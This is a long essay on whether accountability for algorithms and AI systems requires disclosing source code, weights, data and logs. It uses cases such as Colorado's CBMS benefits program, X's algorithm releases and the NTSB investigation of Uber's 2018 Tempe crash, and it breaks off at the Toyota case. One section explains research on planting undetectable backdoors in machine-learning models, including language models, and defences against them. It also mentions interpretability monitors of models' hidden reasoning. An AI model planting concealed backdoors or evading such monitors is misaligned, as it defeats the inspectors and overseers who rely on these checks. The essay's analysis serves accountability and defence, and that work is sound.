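# Does AI accountability require disclosing source code?

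## The question, and the argument for disclosure

Publishing source code is one of the oldest remedies lawyers have proposed for automated decisions that outsiders cannot check. In the 2000s the US state of Colorado used a program called CBMS to decide who could have food stamps and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Apparently because of a programming error, it held breast cancer patients to income and asset limits that federal and state law did not allow. A patient had little chance of finding this out. CBMS kept no record of how it reached a decision, and when the law professor Danielle Citron filed a records request for the program's decision tables and the programmers' notes, she got only later corrections to the tables. She describes the case in *Technological Due Process* (2008).

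Governments and companies now routinely use software to make decisions. Programs count votes, approve loans, select tax returns for audit and deny visas, as Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) note in *Accountable Algorithms*. When a program causes an accident or makes a wrong decision about a person, someone outside the organisation that built it has to find out what happened and who is accountable. People disagree about whether that outsider needs the source code. Their answers range from "always" to "hardly ever", partly because they mean different things by the question.

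### What there is to disclose

Suppose an agency uses a program to handle claims for a heating allowance. The program's source code is the human-readable instructions that programmers wrote. One instruction might be to refuse any household with an income above $1,500 a month. Before the program can run, other software usually translates the source code into a compiled program, a long series of machine operations that a processor can execute but a person can read only with great effort. An agency that bought its software may run the compiled program for years without ever seeing the source code.

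Now suppose the agency adds a component that estimates how likely a claim is to be fraudulent. Its programmers write a procedure for learning the rule from examples, rather than the rule itself. The procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called the model weights, until the estimates fit the training data, which are thousands of old claims that inspectors have already checked. The weights hold most of what the system has learned. Someone with the source code but not the weights would know how the agency trained the system, but not much about what makes a claim look suspicious.

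An event log is a time-stamped record of what the system sensed, computed and did. It might show that at 10:42 on 3 March the program read an income of $1,620, applied the income rule and refused the claim. Citron calls such a record an audit trail, and wants it to include the rule behind every small step of a decision and the names of the officials who entered the facts. Source code covers every claim that anyone might make, so a claimant who only wants to know why her own application failed might well do better with the log of her claim.

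In public debate, people may use "the algorithm" to mean any of these, so a demand to open the algorithm is hard to interpret. In *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, danah boyd (2016) used Facebook's News Feed as an example. The feed ranks posts for each user by comparing that user's data with everyone else's. A regulator who obtained the algorithm without the data would therefore learn nothing, but handing over the data would violate users' privacy.

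### Transparency and accountability

Transparency is the degree to which a given audience can find out how a system works and what it did. The definition includes the audience because, as Kemper and Kolkman (2019) observe in *Transparent to whom?*, an organisation can share all its documentation, procedures and code and still not be transparent if the audience cannot understand them.

*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which an actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum that can question, judge and possibly punish the actor. The actor might be a ministry or a software firm, and the forum a court, an oversight committee or a journalist. Anyone designing such an arrangement must settle who answers to whom, for what and under which circumstances.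 A program cannot be the actor because it has no moral agency, and Cooper and colleagues dislike the popular phrase "accountable algorithms" because it suggests otherwise.

Transparency and accountability can each exist without the other. If the agency published every line of the heating program, a reader might spot an income limit lower than the one in the statute and write to complain. If the agency ignores the letter and no court or ombudsman has power over it, the program is transparent but nobody is accountable for it. The reverse happens when a claimant appeals and a tribunal orders the agency to justify its refusal. A caseworker applies the statute by hand and finds that the household qualified, and the agency pays the arrears and a penalty. The agency has then answered for its decision without anyone examining the code. But the program still contains the faulty line and will go on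 refusing other households, most of which will never appeal.

In *Seeing without knowing* (2016), the media scholars Ananny and Crawford challenge the assumption that whoever can see a system can know how it works and therefore govern it. They list ten ways this fails. Some concern power. Exposure works only on those it can hurt, and they suspect it can't hurt data brokers, the firms that trade in personal records. Some concern volume, as when an organisation answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. Others are technical. Engineers with complete access to image-recognition systems that mislabelled Black people could not say exactly where the fault lay, and source code, even with all the training data, gives only a snapshot of a system that keeps changing. Ananny and Crawford would rather have investigators look across a system, at the people and institutions around the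 software, than inside it. But they grant that access to code may be necessary for holding a system to account, and argue mainly that seeing a system is not enough.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding anyone accountable when software does harm. Cooper and colleagues later revisited them for systems that learn from data.

- "Many hands": so many people contribute to a system that no one of them is plainly to blame. Machine learning makes this worse, because builders often start from a model that another company has already trained, and that model has many hands behind it too.
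- "Bugs": developers present errors as a natural hazard of software. With a learned model the excuse becomes more plausible. If a skin-cancer detector performs at its promised accuracy of 94%, its makers can describe each missed tumour as one of the expected 6%.
- The computer as scapegoat: people blame the machine, which Nissenbaum compared to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
- Ownership without liability: firms claim strong property rights in their software while disclaiming responsibility for what it does. Cooper and colleagues add that suppliers refuse to let independent auditors examine their systems, on the ground that the contents are trade secrets.

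Disclosing source code acts most directly on the last of these, and only on the half that consists of secrecy. It may help with "bugs", because someone reading the code can sometimes tell a careless mistake from an unavoidable error. It does less about many hands, since a court cannot learn from a list of components who decided to combine them. For harms of that sort, Cooper and colleagues recommend strict liability, under which the party best placed to prevent a harm pays for it without proof of fault. They distinguish this from accountability, which requires an explanation rather than compensation. Still, victims have much less use for the code if they don't have to prove fault.

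### Disclosure to whom

Disclosure here means giving an outsider access to a system's internals. It has at least five levels, depending on who the outsider is.

- The public. Anyone may read the code. A New York City bill of 2017, which Katyal (2019) discusses in *The Paradox of Source Code Secrecy*, would have had agencies publish the source code of their automated processing. In Spain a long lawsuit over BOSCO, a program that decides who gets a discount on electricity, turned on a similar demand.
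- A court and the opposing experts. A judge orders the owner to show the code to named people, usually under a protective order, which sets the conditions of inspection and forbids them to pass the material on.
- A regulator. Georgetown Law (2024) sets out what public agencies need from the firms they oversee. They should be able to send test inputs to a system and observe the outputs. Depending on context they should also get disclosures that may include source code, data and weights, and in some cases everything necessary to reproduce the system.
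- An auditor, meaning someone other than the builder who examines the system against stated criteria. Some auditors get white-box access, which lets them inspect and run the code and weights. Others get black-box access: they can send inputs and see outputs, and nothing more.
- Nobody. The builder keeps the internals to itself, and outsiders judge the system by what it does to them.

Many quarrels about disclosure are between people with different grades in mind. Citron wrote that vendors should release their systems' source code to the public. boyd told a roundtable in the European Parliament that putting complex code in the public domain does very little for accountability. Her evidence was Heartbleed, a security flaw that entered OpenSSL, a widely used piece of encryption software, in 2011. The code was public, thousands of expert programmers worked with it, businesses had every reason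 to want it sound, and nobody noticed the flaw until 2014. This tells against relying on the crowd to find faults. Someone could accept all of it and still want a regulator to have the code of a benefits program, together with staff paid to read it and the power to demand explanations. (Heartbleed isn't irrelevant to that regulator, of course, since good readers missed the flaw for more than two years.)

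Some of the objections that Kroll and colleagues raise to full transparency depend on who sees the code. They worry that it would let tax cheats and terrorists game the systems that select them for scrutiny, and that it would expose trade secrets. Both worries shrink if only a regulator's engineers see the code, since they are not trying to evade scrutiny and do not normally sell a competing product. Kroll and colleagues also point out that even experts often struggle to predict from source code what a program will do, and a regulator would face the same difficulty as anyone else.

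One recent proposal includes such grades. In *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) distinguish three partly overlapping audiences: the people a system decides about, the general public, and commercial competitors. Each would use different information for different ends. They suggest, for example, publishing a system's error rates while revealing its code only to regulators. Citron herself thought that public safety might justify exempting the US government's "No Fly" list from a rule of open code. She suggested giving independent advisory boards test data to find the list's false matches, which is closer to an audit.

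### The argument in three premises

Put at its plainest, the case for disclosure goes like this:

1. Accountability requires that an outsider can establish what a system did, why it did it, and whether that was allowed.
2. An outsider cannot establish this without the source code.
3. The harm that disclosure does is not greater than the gain.

Therefore the law should require disclosure.

The first premise follows more or less from the definition of accountability, since a forum that can't find out what happened has nothing to question anyone about. But the premise is met if one competent outsider can find out. Taking the conclusion to mean publication, which would give everyone access, therefore needs a further argument.

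Citron supplies much of the support for the second premise. Her central observation is that programmers change legal rules when they translate them into code, usually without meaning to. CBMS asked food stamp applicants whether they were "beggars", which in her view arguably amounted to a new rule that the agency should have put out for public comment. Someone who read only the written policy would have misunderstood what the state was doing. In *Open Code Governance*, an essay from the same year, she went further and argued that no one can see how a system operates without its source code. *Are You Being Evaluated Fairly?*, a blog post about her talk on that essay, mentions an automated loan program, studied by Nissenbaum, that marked applicants down for living in certain areas. Rejected applicants would not see that their address had counted against them. However, a tester could have caught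 this from outside by submitting pairs of applications that differed only in the address.

She proposed that the federal budget office make the use of open code a condition of technology funding, that state budget offices do the same for local purchases, or that legislators mandate it. She did not think code would be enough by itself, and in the same article she also asked for event logs, test cases written by independent policy experts, and review boards that would give the public a voice.

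Advocates of free software, which anyone may read, change and share, reached a similar position from a different starting point. Samir (2008), writing on the blog *Decoding Liberation*, described technological opacity as one way the powerful escape scrutiny. He argued that once governments delegate their functions to programs, the demand for free software matters far more than it would as an engineering preference.

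The legal scholar Frank Pasquale gave the cause of disclosure its best-known image, the black box, in *The Black Box Society* (2015). The book starts from the idea that we cannot investigate a subject about which nothing is known. That is hard to deny, but it is weaker than the second premise, because a person may know a good deal about a system without having its code. Pasquale was also guarded about the third premise. In an interview that Guo and Levin published under the same title, he recalled that in the book he had been "very cautious" about making algorithms public and had weighed firms' trade secrets against the public's right to know. By the time of the interview, he had stopped weighing the two, at least for systems that rank and rate people, where he considered trade secrecy inappropriate.

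Most opponents dispute the second premise. Kroll and colleagues hold that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Coglianese and Lehr (2019), writing about machine learning in government, argue that an agency can meet the demand for transparency by explaining an algorithm's purpose, design and basic functioning. boyd doubts that accountability needs algorithmic transparency, but is certain that it needs agreement on what counts as fair, which code cannot supply.

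Kroll and colleagues, among others, object to the third premise because they fear gaming or the loss of trade secrets. Cofone and Strandburg reply that the people who raise these fears have their own interests. A firm may claim secrecy sincerely or to hide a system that serves the firm better than the public, and an outsider can't easily tell which. Cofone and Strandburg would therefore treat such claims as open to rebuttal. They also think secrecy is justified much less often than people assume once the law can choose among degrees of disclosure.

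One reason for disclosure doesn't fit into the three premises. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* describes how efforts at openness have moved away from source code and data towards accountability and a right to an explanation. It treats these efforts as essential but not as a replacement for transparency law, because they leave out the participatory values behind the US Freedom of Information Act. A citizen may want to read the code of a benefits program to argue about the rule in it, whether or not the program has ever made a mistake. On that view, a government might have to publish its code even if the second premise were false.

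## What source code reveals about an AI system

Suppose the heating agency gives an outside expert every file its programmers wrote, and she has to find out why the program refused a household and whether it will refuse others. Kroll and colleagues argue that the code will often not be enough. Part of their argument applies to all software, and part only to systems that learn.

### Reading and running a program

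Programmers check software by reading its code without running it (static analysis) and by running it and looking at what it does (dynamic testing).

An expert who reads the source code can learn what data the program takes in, what sort of answers it produces, and where it branches. If one line refuses every household with an income above $1,500, she knows the limit and that this line treats $1,600 and $16,000 alike. But readers can miss errors. The Heartbleed bug escaped both human readers and the best commercial bug-finding tools. The tools' makers had designed them for that class of error, but the structure of this one was subtly different from what they had planned for. Some programmers also hide misbehavior deliberately. The Underhanded C Contest invites entrants to write code that passes visual inspection but secretly misbehaves, for instance by miscounting votes.

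The code also doesn't record the conditions under which the program ran. Most programs rely on libraries, which are collections of functions written by other people, and the same line of code can do something quite different with another version of a library. Programs that draw random samples have long used the time of day as a starting value, so they pick different samples at 9:00 and 9:01. Without a record of the versions, the settings and the time, the expert may be unable to reconstruct what the program did on 3 March.

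Running the program fills some of these gaps, but there can be too many possible inputs to test them all. A claim form with 60 yes/no questions allows about 1.15 billion billion different sets of answers. At a million tests a second, she would need roughly 36,500 years to finish. She can't be certain about a claim she hasn't tested, even if it differs only slightly from one she has. And if two similar claims get different results, she can't determine why from the outputs alone. The programmers may have written a special case, the claims may fall on opposite sides of a sensible limit, or the rule may be erratic.

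The two methods work much better together. If the code shows that the program uses question 17 only to choose the language of the letter, she can leave that question out and halve the number of tests. If she can establish that the program handles all incomes up to $1,500 identically, one test covers them all. Kroll and colleagues make this point, and it is a good argument for disclosure, though their article mostly argues against relying on it. Anyone with the code can run every test an outsider could and can also choose better tests.

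### What no checker can do

There is also a theoretical limit, which Alan Turing found in the 1930s. No checker can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually finish or run for ever. This is called the halting problem. If such a checker existed, someone could write a contrary program that takes the text of any program and uses the checker to predict whether that program would finish if given its own text as input. The contrary program would then do the opposite, running for ever if the prediction is "finishes" and stopping if it is "runs for ever". When the contrary program is given its own text, either prediction is wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

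Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends the result to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. One such property is refusing at least one household that qualifies. For any program P and any input to it, one can write a benefits program that first runs P on that input and then, if P finishes, refuses everybody. This program refuses a qualifying household exactly when P finishes. A checker that could detect wrongful refusals in every possible program would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

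I̶t is easy to make too much of this.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works on every program, but an expert may still be able to prove something about a particular one. For a dozen income rules, that may take an afternoon. Aerospace engineers already use static methods to make sure that guidance software never crashes. Kroll and colleagues conclude that builders who want outsiders to be able to verify a property should design the program for that purpose, ideally with a machine-checkable proof attached. That seems right, but an agency couldn't reasonably cite the theorem as a ground for keeping its code secret.

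### Cheaper readers

A year after *Accountable Algorithms*, its lead author, Kroll (2018), argued in *The fallacy of inscrutability* that algorithms are fundamentally understandable. This is hard to dispute for programs made of written rules, like Colorado's CBMS. Given enough time, a competent reader can find the line in such a program that sets an unlawful income limit.

The main expense in checking source code used to be the reviewers' time, and AI has greatly reduced it. In August 2025 DARPA, a research agency of the US military, held the final of a contest for automated systems that find and repair flaws in software. The systems analysed 54 million lines of code and found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted and 18 that they had not, at an average cost of about $152 per task. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team*, language models are also making formal verification feasible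 at a much larger scale. This is the stronger kind of checking that Kroll and colleagues recommend, in which a mathematical proof shows that a program meets its specification.

These results apply only partly to benefits programs, because an income limit of $1,500 is wrong only if the statute sets a different one, whereas a security flaw is a flaw in any program. To flag the CBMS question about whether applicants were "beggars", a tool would have to compare the code with the food stamp rules, and a lawyer would have to determine what the rules meant. Still, a 2017 argument that few people had the resources to read a large program is now much weaker.

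### When the rule lies in the weights

Cheap reading helps much less if nobody wrote the rule down. Consider a lender whose program computes a score p from an applicant's income and postcode:

z = b + w1 · income + w2 · postcode

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The program approves the loan if p exceeds 0.5. The numbers b, w1 and w2 are weights set during training. The example below shows the results under two sets of weights for an applicant with income 2 and postcode 1, in whatever units the lender uses.

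| b | w1 | w2 | z | p | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | approved |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | −1 | 0.27 | refused |

The code is identical in both rows. Since p exceeds 0.5 exactly when z is above zero, the weights in the upper row result in approval for anyone with an income above 1, wherever they live. With the weights in the lower row, the threshold is still 1 in postcode 0 but rises to 3 in postcode 1. Someone who had only the code could not tell which rule the lender used. This is why Kroll and colleagues think machine learning is particularly ill-suited to source code analysis.

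The code is still worth having. It shows that the lender uses postcodes at all, which a rejected applicant might never have guessed. It also shows a tester what to ask. If she can submit made-up applications and see p, she can convert each p back into z, and three applications are enough. Income 0 with postcode 0 gives her b, income 1 with postcode 0 gives b + w1, and income 0 with postcode 1 gives b + w2. Without the formula she wouldn't know that three were enough. (If the lender shows her only approvals and refusals, she needs more attempts, and learns where the boundary lies but not the weights themselves.)

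Neither the code nor the weights show why w2 came out at −2. Perhaps people in postcode 1 defaulted more often, or perhaps an earlier lender had charged them so much that they fell behind. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, Kim (2017) observes that bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code. Kim is criticizing their confidence in technical tools, but the point applies equally to confidence in disclosure.

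### The parts of an agent

The lender's model has three weights, while a large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text, has billions or trillions. An agent is such a model connected to other software so that it can act. Suppose the heating agency now uses an agent to read claimants' letters, look up their incomes and decide their claims, and it wrongly refuses a woman who has a lodger. The expert could ask for six things.

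- The training code. This would show her how the builder trained the model and what it rewarded, but nothing about lodgers.
- The weights. With these and the software to run them, she can put the letter through the model again and vary it. She might replace "lodger" with "son" and see whether the answer changes.
- The training data. A search might turn up the source of a mistaken idea about benefits, though no one could read all of it.
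- The system prompt. These are the agency's standing instructions, in ordinary language, which the model receives ahead of every letter. If they include "count a lodger's rent as income", she may have her answer within a minute. However, a model does not always follow its instructions.
- The tools. These are conventional programs that the agent calls, for example to fetch a tax record. One of them may have returned last year's income, and she can find that sort of fault by reading.
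- The serving code. This software passes text to the model and returns the answer. It may have cut the letter off after two pages, before the payslips. It also sets how much chance enters into the choice of each word, so the same letter can get a different answer on another day.

Several of the most likely faults are in parts that people can read, but different organisations hold those parts. The agency has the system prompt and probably the tools, while the company that built the model has the training code and the data, and often keeps the weights on its own computers. A court order requiring the agency to disclose "the source code" might produce the tools and little else. To learn which part failed, the expert would also want the event log, which shows what text the model received and what the tools returned.

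The software industry also debates which parts of a system a developer must share before calling it open. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, published version 1.0 of a definition for AI. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system, so the developer has to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

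The definition doesn't require the data, partly because the law forbids sharing some of it, such as medical records. Some free software advocates objected that nobody can properly study a system without its data. Meta, which favoured a looser definition, called its Llama models open source although it had released the weights under a restrictive licence and withheld the training data. Many people call such models "open-weight" instead. Open weights are far more useful to the expert than open training code, since she can experiment on the model as often as she likes. But if she wants to know where a bias came from, as with the lender's −2, she still needs the data.

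### How far anyone can read weights

Someone with the weights can compute every step by which the model arrived at its answer without understanding those steps. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer networks into parts that people can follow, but two of the best-known teams have scaled back this ambition. In a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith describes how Google DeepMind's team turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. Lindsey (2026) reports a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team there had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

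Some of that work is close to what an investigator would want. Lindsey describes forensic inquiries into why a model misbehaved, which often depend on what it was "thinking" when it acted. The team is also building monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, though it does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard. It wants them because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it out, so people who see only the outputs and the written reasoning may catch fewer problems.

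Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are much more hopeful. The dispute concerns neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. Earlier researchers had found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, including one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and many concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), found that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) highlights the study's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a model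 raised its prediction error by only 2.9%.

Cammarata calls the essay an informal working hypothesis, and testingthewaters notes that outsiders don't know whether the methods carry over to the unpublished designs of the leading laboratories. Even if they do, an investigator has to explain how a great many neurons together produced one refusal, and a good description of each neuron may not be enough. For now, she would probably learn more from rerunning the model on altered letters than from trying to interpret its neurons.

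### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

A dishonest builder could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only someone with a secret can trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train its loan model. The model does well on every test, but the firm can tell a favoured customer how to change a few details of an application very slightly so that the model approves it.

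One of their two main results concerns an inspector with black-box access. The firm can take any model that sorts cases into classes and add a hidden check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If secure signature schemes exist, as nearly all cryptographers believe, an inspector without the key will never find a valid signature by sending inputs. Someone who could look inside the model might well notice the check.

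The other result is more troubling for advocates of disclosure, because the inspector also has the weights and the training data. The firm trains the model by an ordinary method but secretly rigs the method's random numbers. No efficient procedure can then tell the rigged model from an honestly trained one. The proof assumes that no feasible computation can solve a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors. It also covers only a fairly simple learning technique, random Fourier features, and not the large networks behind today's language models.

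Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) later extended the attack to deep networks and language models, with the added assumption that the builder can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can work out how it operates. Such scrambling exists in theory but is still highly impractical. In the same year Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed that a user can sometimes neutralise a backdoor without finding it. The user gives the model many random variations of the suspicious application, rather than the application itself, and works out the right answer from the replies, so the trigger never reaches the model. This works only where the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern, such as a nearly straight line.

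I don't think these results make inspection pointless, since careless builders are surely commoner than cryptographically skilled saboteurs.

  

An inspection that finds nothing wrong with the finished model is weaker evidence than it looks. An examiner who suspects fraud should also ask to check how the model was trained, including where the random numbers came from.

### Whether the disclosed code is the code that ran

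A backdoor in an ordinary program can also be invisible in its source code. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained how in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He showed how to alter a compiler, the software that translates source code, so that it added a second password that he knew whenever it translated the Unix login program. Anyone who read the login program's source would find nothing wrong, though they might find the alteration in the compiler's source. But compilers are themselves translated by compilers, so Thompson made his recognise its own source as well and reinsert both alterations whenever it translated itself. He could then delete them from the source. All the published code would be clean, and each new copy of the login program would still accept his password.

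The usual way to check that a program was made from its published source is a reproducible build. Developers arrange the translation so that the same source always yields an identical compiled program, which it normally doesn't because compilers record details such as the date. Independent people can then translate the published source themselves and compare the result with the program in use. If they all use the same corrupted compiler, they will all get the same corrupted result, but the programmer David A. Wheeler found a way to detect this. He translates the suspect compiler's source with a second, unrelated compiler, uses the resulting compiler to translate the same source again, and checks whether the final result is identical to the suspect compiler. To fool this test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers.

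Checking whether published code matches the program an agency runs requires access to that program, so people who have only the published code cannot do it. The British centre that examined Huawei's network equipment struggled for years to match the code it had read to the products in use.

Source code also cannot show whether a program that relies on chance was run fairly. Kroll and colleagues illustrate this with a lottery in which a public program gives each entrant a random number and the lowest numbers win. Even if the code is correct, an official could run it a hundred times and publish the list that includes his cousin. The program could have produced that list on its first run, so no one can prove from the code that he cheated. Kroll and colleagues propose cryptographic methods that would bind the official to a single run. They also note that some systems update themselves after every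 decision. To reproduce such a system, an expert would need the code, the data, and an exact record of when the system received each piece of data.

### X publishes its algorithm

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published parts of its recommendation code, beginning on 31 March 2023. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains that models learned how to rank tweets from data on users' past engagement, so the code did not directly specify the ranking. Twitter released neither the models nor the data. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, lists other omissions, including feature sets and key parameters.

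Still, outsiders learned that the code contained multipliers for users with verified status, which Twitter had begun to sell. One commentator pointed out that if this amounted to paid promotion, the US consumer protection regulator might require Twitter to label the posts as advertisements. Elon Musk, the company's owner, had more or less announced the boost already, but the code was better evidence of it. Twitter also revealed how it weighted different reactions. For instance, a reply that drew an answer from the original author counted as much as 75 retweets.

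In January 2026 X published what PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) described as the complete code of a new system for ranking posts. Musk promised a new release every four weeks. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) were unimpressed. The old system had calculated a post's score from its likes, shares and replies. The new one used a large language model to predict whether a given user would like or share the post, so more of the scoring rule was in the model's weights rather than the code. X withheld the model and the training data. Citing security, it also withheld how much each type of reaction counted, which it had published in 2023. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, had the code but lacked the model needed to run the algorithm.

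The code X released revealed a few small details, such as a filter that removes posts more than a day old, but it also prompted a good deal of false confidence. A post with more than 350,000 views told users that X would "reward people who conversate", and others recommended video or sticking to one subject. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said that no one could draw such conclusions from what X had released. He worried that the release gave a pretence of transparency without making real oversight easier.

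X went further in August 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that X added the working weights for each kind of reaction, the filters that keep posts out of people's feeds, and Phoenix, the ranking model. Readers could now see that copying a link to a post counts 40 times as much as liking it, and that the system gives new authors a bonus. PCWPlus' *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat* cites an estimate that the published code had grown ten to fifteen times larger. The release answered several of the complaints from January by adding weights and settings as well as code.

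The published code could not by itself show that X's servers run it. Musk seems to have recognized this problem. In July, he had promised to open the whole codebase after a security review and to invite outside reviewers to check that the running system matched the published code (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* (Hutchinson, 2026) noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short.

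The August code came with a tool that may matter more to most users than the code itself. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that the tool shows people any labels that might limit who sees their accounts and posts. Someone who suspects that X is hiding her posts can check for labels without reading any code, but she has to trust that X's list is complete.

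## Accident investigation: what finding a cause requires

Accident investigations are a fair test of the second premise, that an outsider cannot establish what a system did, and why, without its source code. If it is true, investigators should fail to find the cause whenever they lack the code. Some have worked without it, and others have had it for months.

An accident raises three questions that are easily confused. The first is what happened, including how fast the car was going, what its sensors detected and when it braked. The second is why the system behaved that way, which could be because of a rule, a fault or something it had learned. The third is whether the maker was at fault, meaning that a careful company would have designed, tested or supervised the system differently. An investigator may know when a car failed to brake without knowing why, or know why without being able to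 say whether the design was reasonable.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in emergencies. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the driving system's records.

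| Seconds before impact | System's label for the woman | Path it predicted for her | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | continued at 44 mph |
| 5.2 | other | standing still | continued |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still | continued |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | continued |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switched between vehicle and other | switched between standing still and along the next lane | continued |
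| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still | continued |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | continued |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane | planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's path | recognised an emergency and held off braking |
| 0.2 | bicycle | in the car's path | sounded an alarm and began a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | – | – | the operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

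The table answers the first question very well, but it does not explain why a car that had detected the woman more than five seconds before the crash did so little. To explain that, the investigators needed the rules that produced the entries.

The system predicted where an object would go partly from where it had been, but one rule discarded that history whenever the object's label changed. The system then treated a woman it had tracked across two lanes as a new object. If the new label was "other", it treated her as stationary. If it was "vehicle" or "bicycle", the system soon predicted that she would travel along her lane like ordinary traffic. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept labelling her a pedestrian, which it never did.

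Another rule covered emergencies, which Uber defined as situations where avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the system suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act. It did not alert her when the second began. After that second, the system braked if it could still prevent a crash without exceeding either limit. Otherwise it sounded an alarm and slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact. Uber told the NTSB that it feared the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist.

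The braking limits and the four seconds of muddled labels did more harm than the one-second delay. At the permitted rate, the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum, but the system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. If the car had braked immediately within the same limits, it would still have hit the pedestrian at roughly 35 mph instead of 39. Nobody could work that out from the log alone, because the log did not contain the limits.

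According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the technical study behind the main findings, Uber explained its design to the investigators and supplied a summary of the data and, on request, a playback of what the sensors had recorded. The study group consisted of an NTSB investigator, the chief of staff of Uber's self-driving division and a director from Volvo. The study does not mention anyone reading the source code.

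The NTSB answered the first question and most of the second using logs, an account of the design and the developer's cooperation. It did not explain why the system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. Source code might not have helped much with that if the system had learned to classify objects from examples. The NTSB treated such mistakes as something to expect from an experimental system and asked why Uber had not guarded against them.

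The investigators also had to trust Uber on some points. The NTSB checked that Uber's data on the car's movements agreed with the data from Volvo's own control modules. But Volvo's modules recorded nothing about labels or predicted paths, so Uber was the only source for the most important columns of the table. Uber also ran the simulation in which its revised software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the crash. There is no sign that Uber misled anyone. It had good reason to cooperate, because it had halted its road tests and Arizona had suspended its permission to run them, but a company facing a billion-dollar lawsuit might have been less forthcoming.

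The evidence on fault had little to do with software. A camera facing the operator showed that she was looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. She told investigators that just before the crash she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status. But the tablet's log contained no such interaction, and records from a streaming service showed that her phone had been playing video for the whole trip.

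Uber's conduct looked poor too. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. It had cameras that could have revealed inattentive operators but rarely checked the footage. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two companies' radars might interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

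The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. The agency does not assign legal blame, and US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages. Prosecutors later charged the operator but not the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Reading all of Uber's code would have revealed the braking rule, but not that the operator was alone in the car.

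### Toyota: one body of code, two conclusions

The Toyota case is better for advocates of disclosure. From the 2002 model year, Toyota replaced the mechanical link between the Camry's accelerator pedal and its throttle, which controls the engine's power, with sensors, a motor and software. Between 2000 and 2010, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, received 3,054 reports of Toyotas accelerating when drivers had not meant them to. NHTSA asked NASA engineers to find out whether the electronics could be responsible, and they published their findings in *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011).

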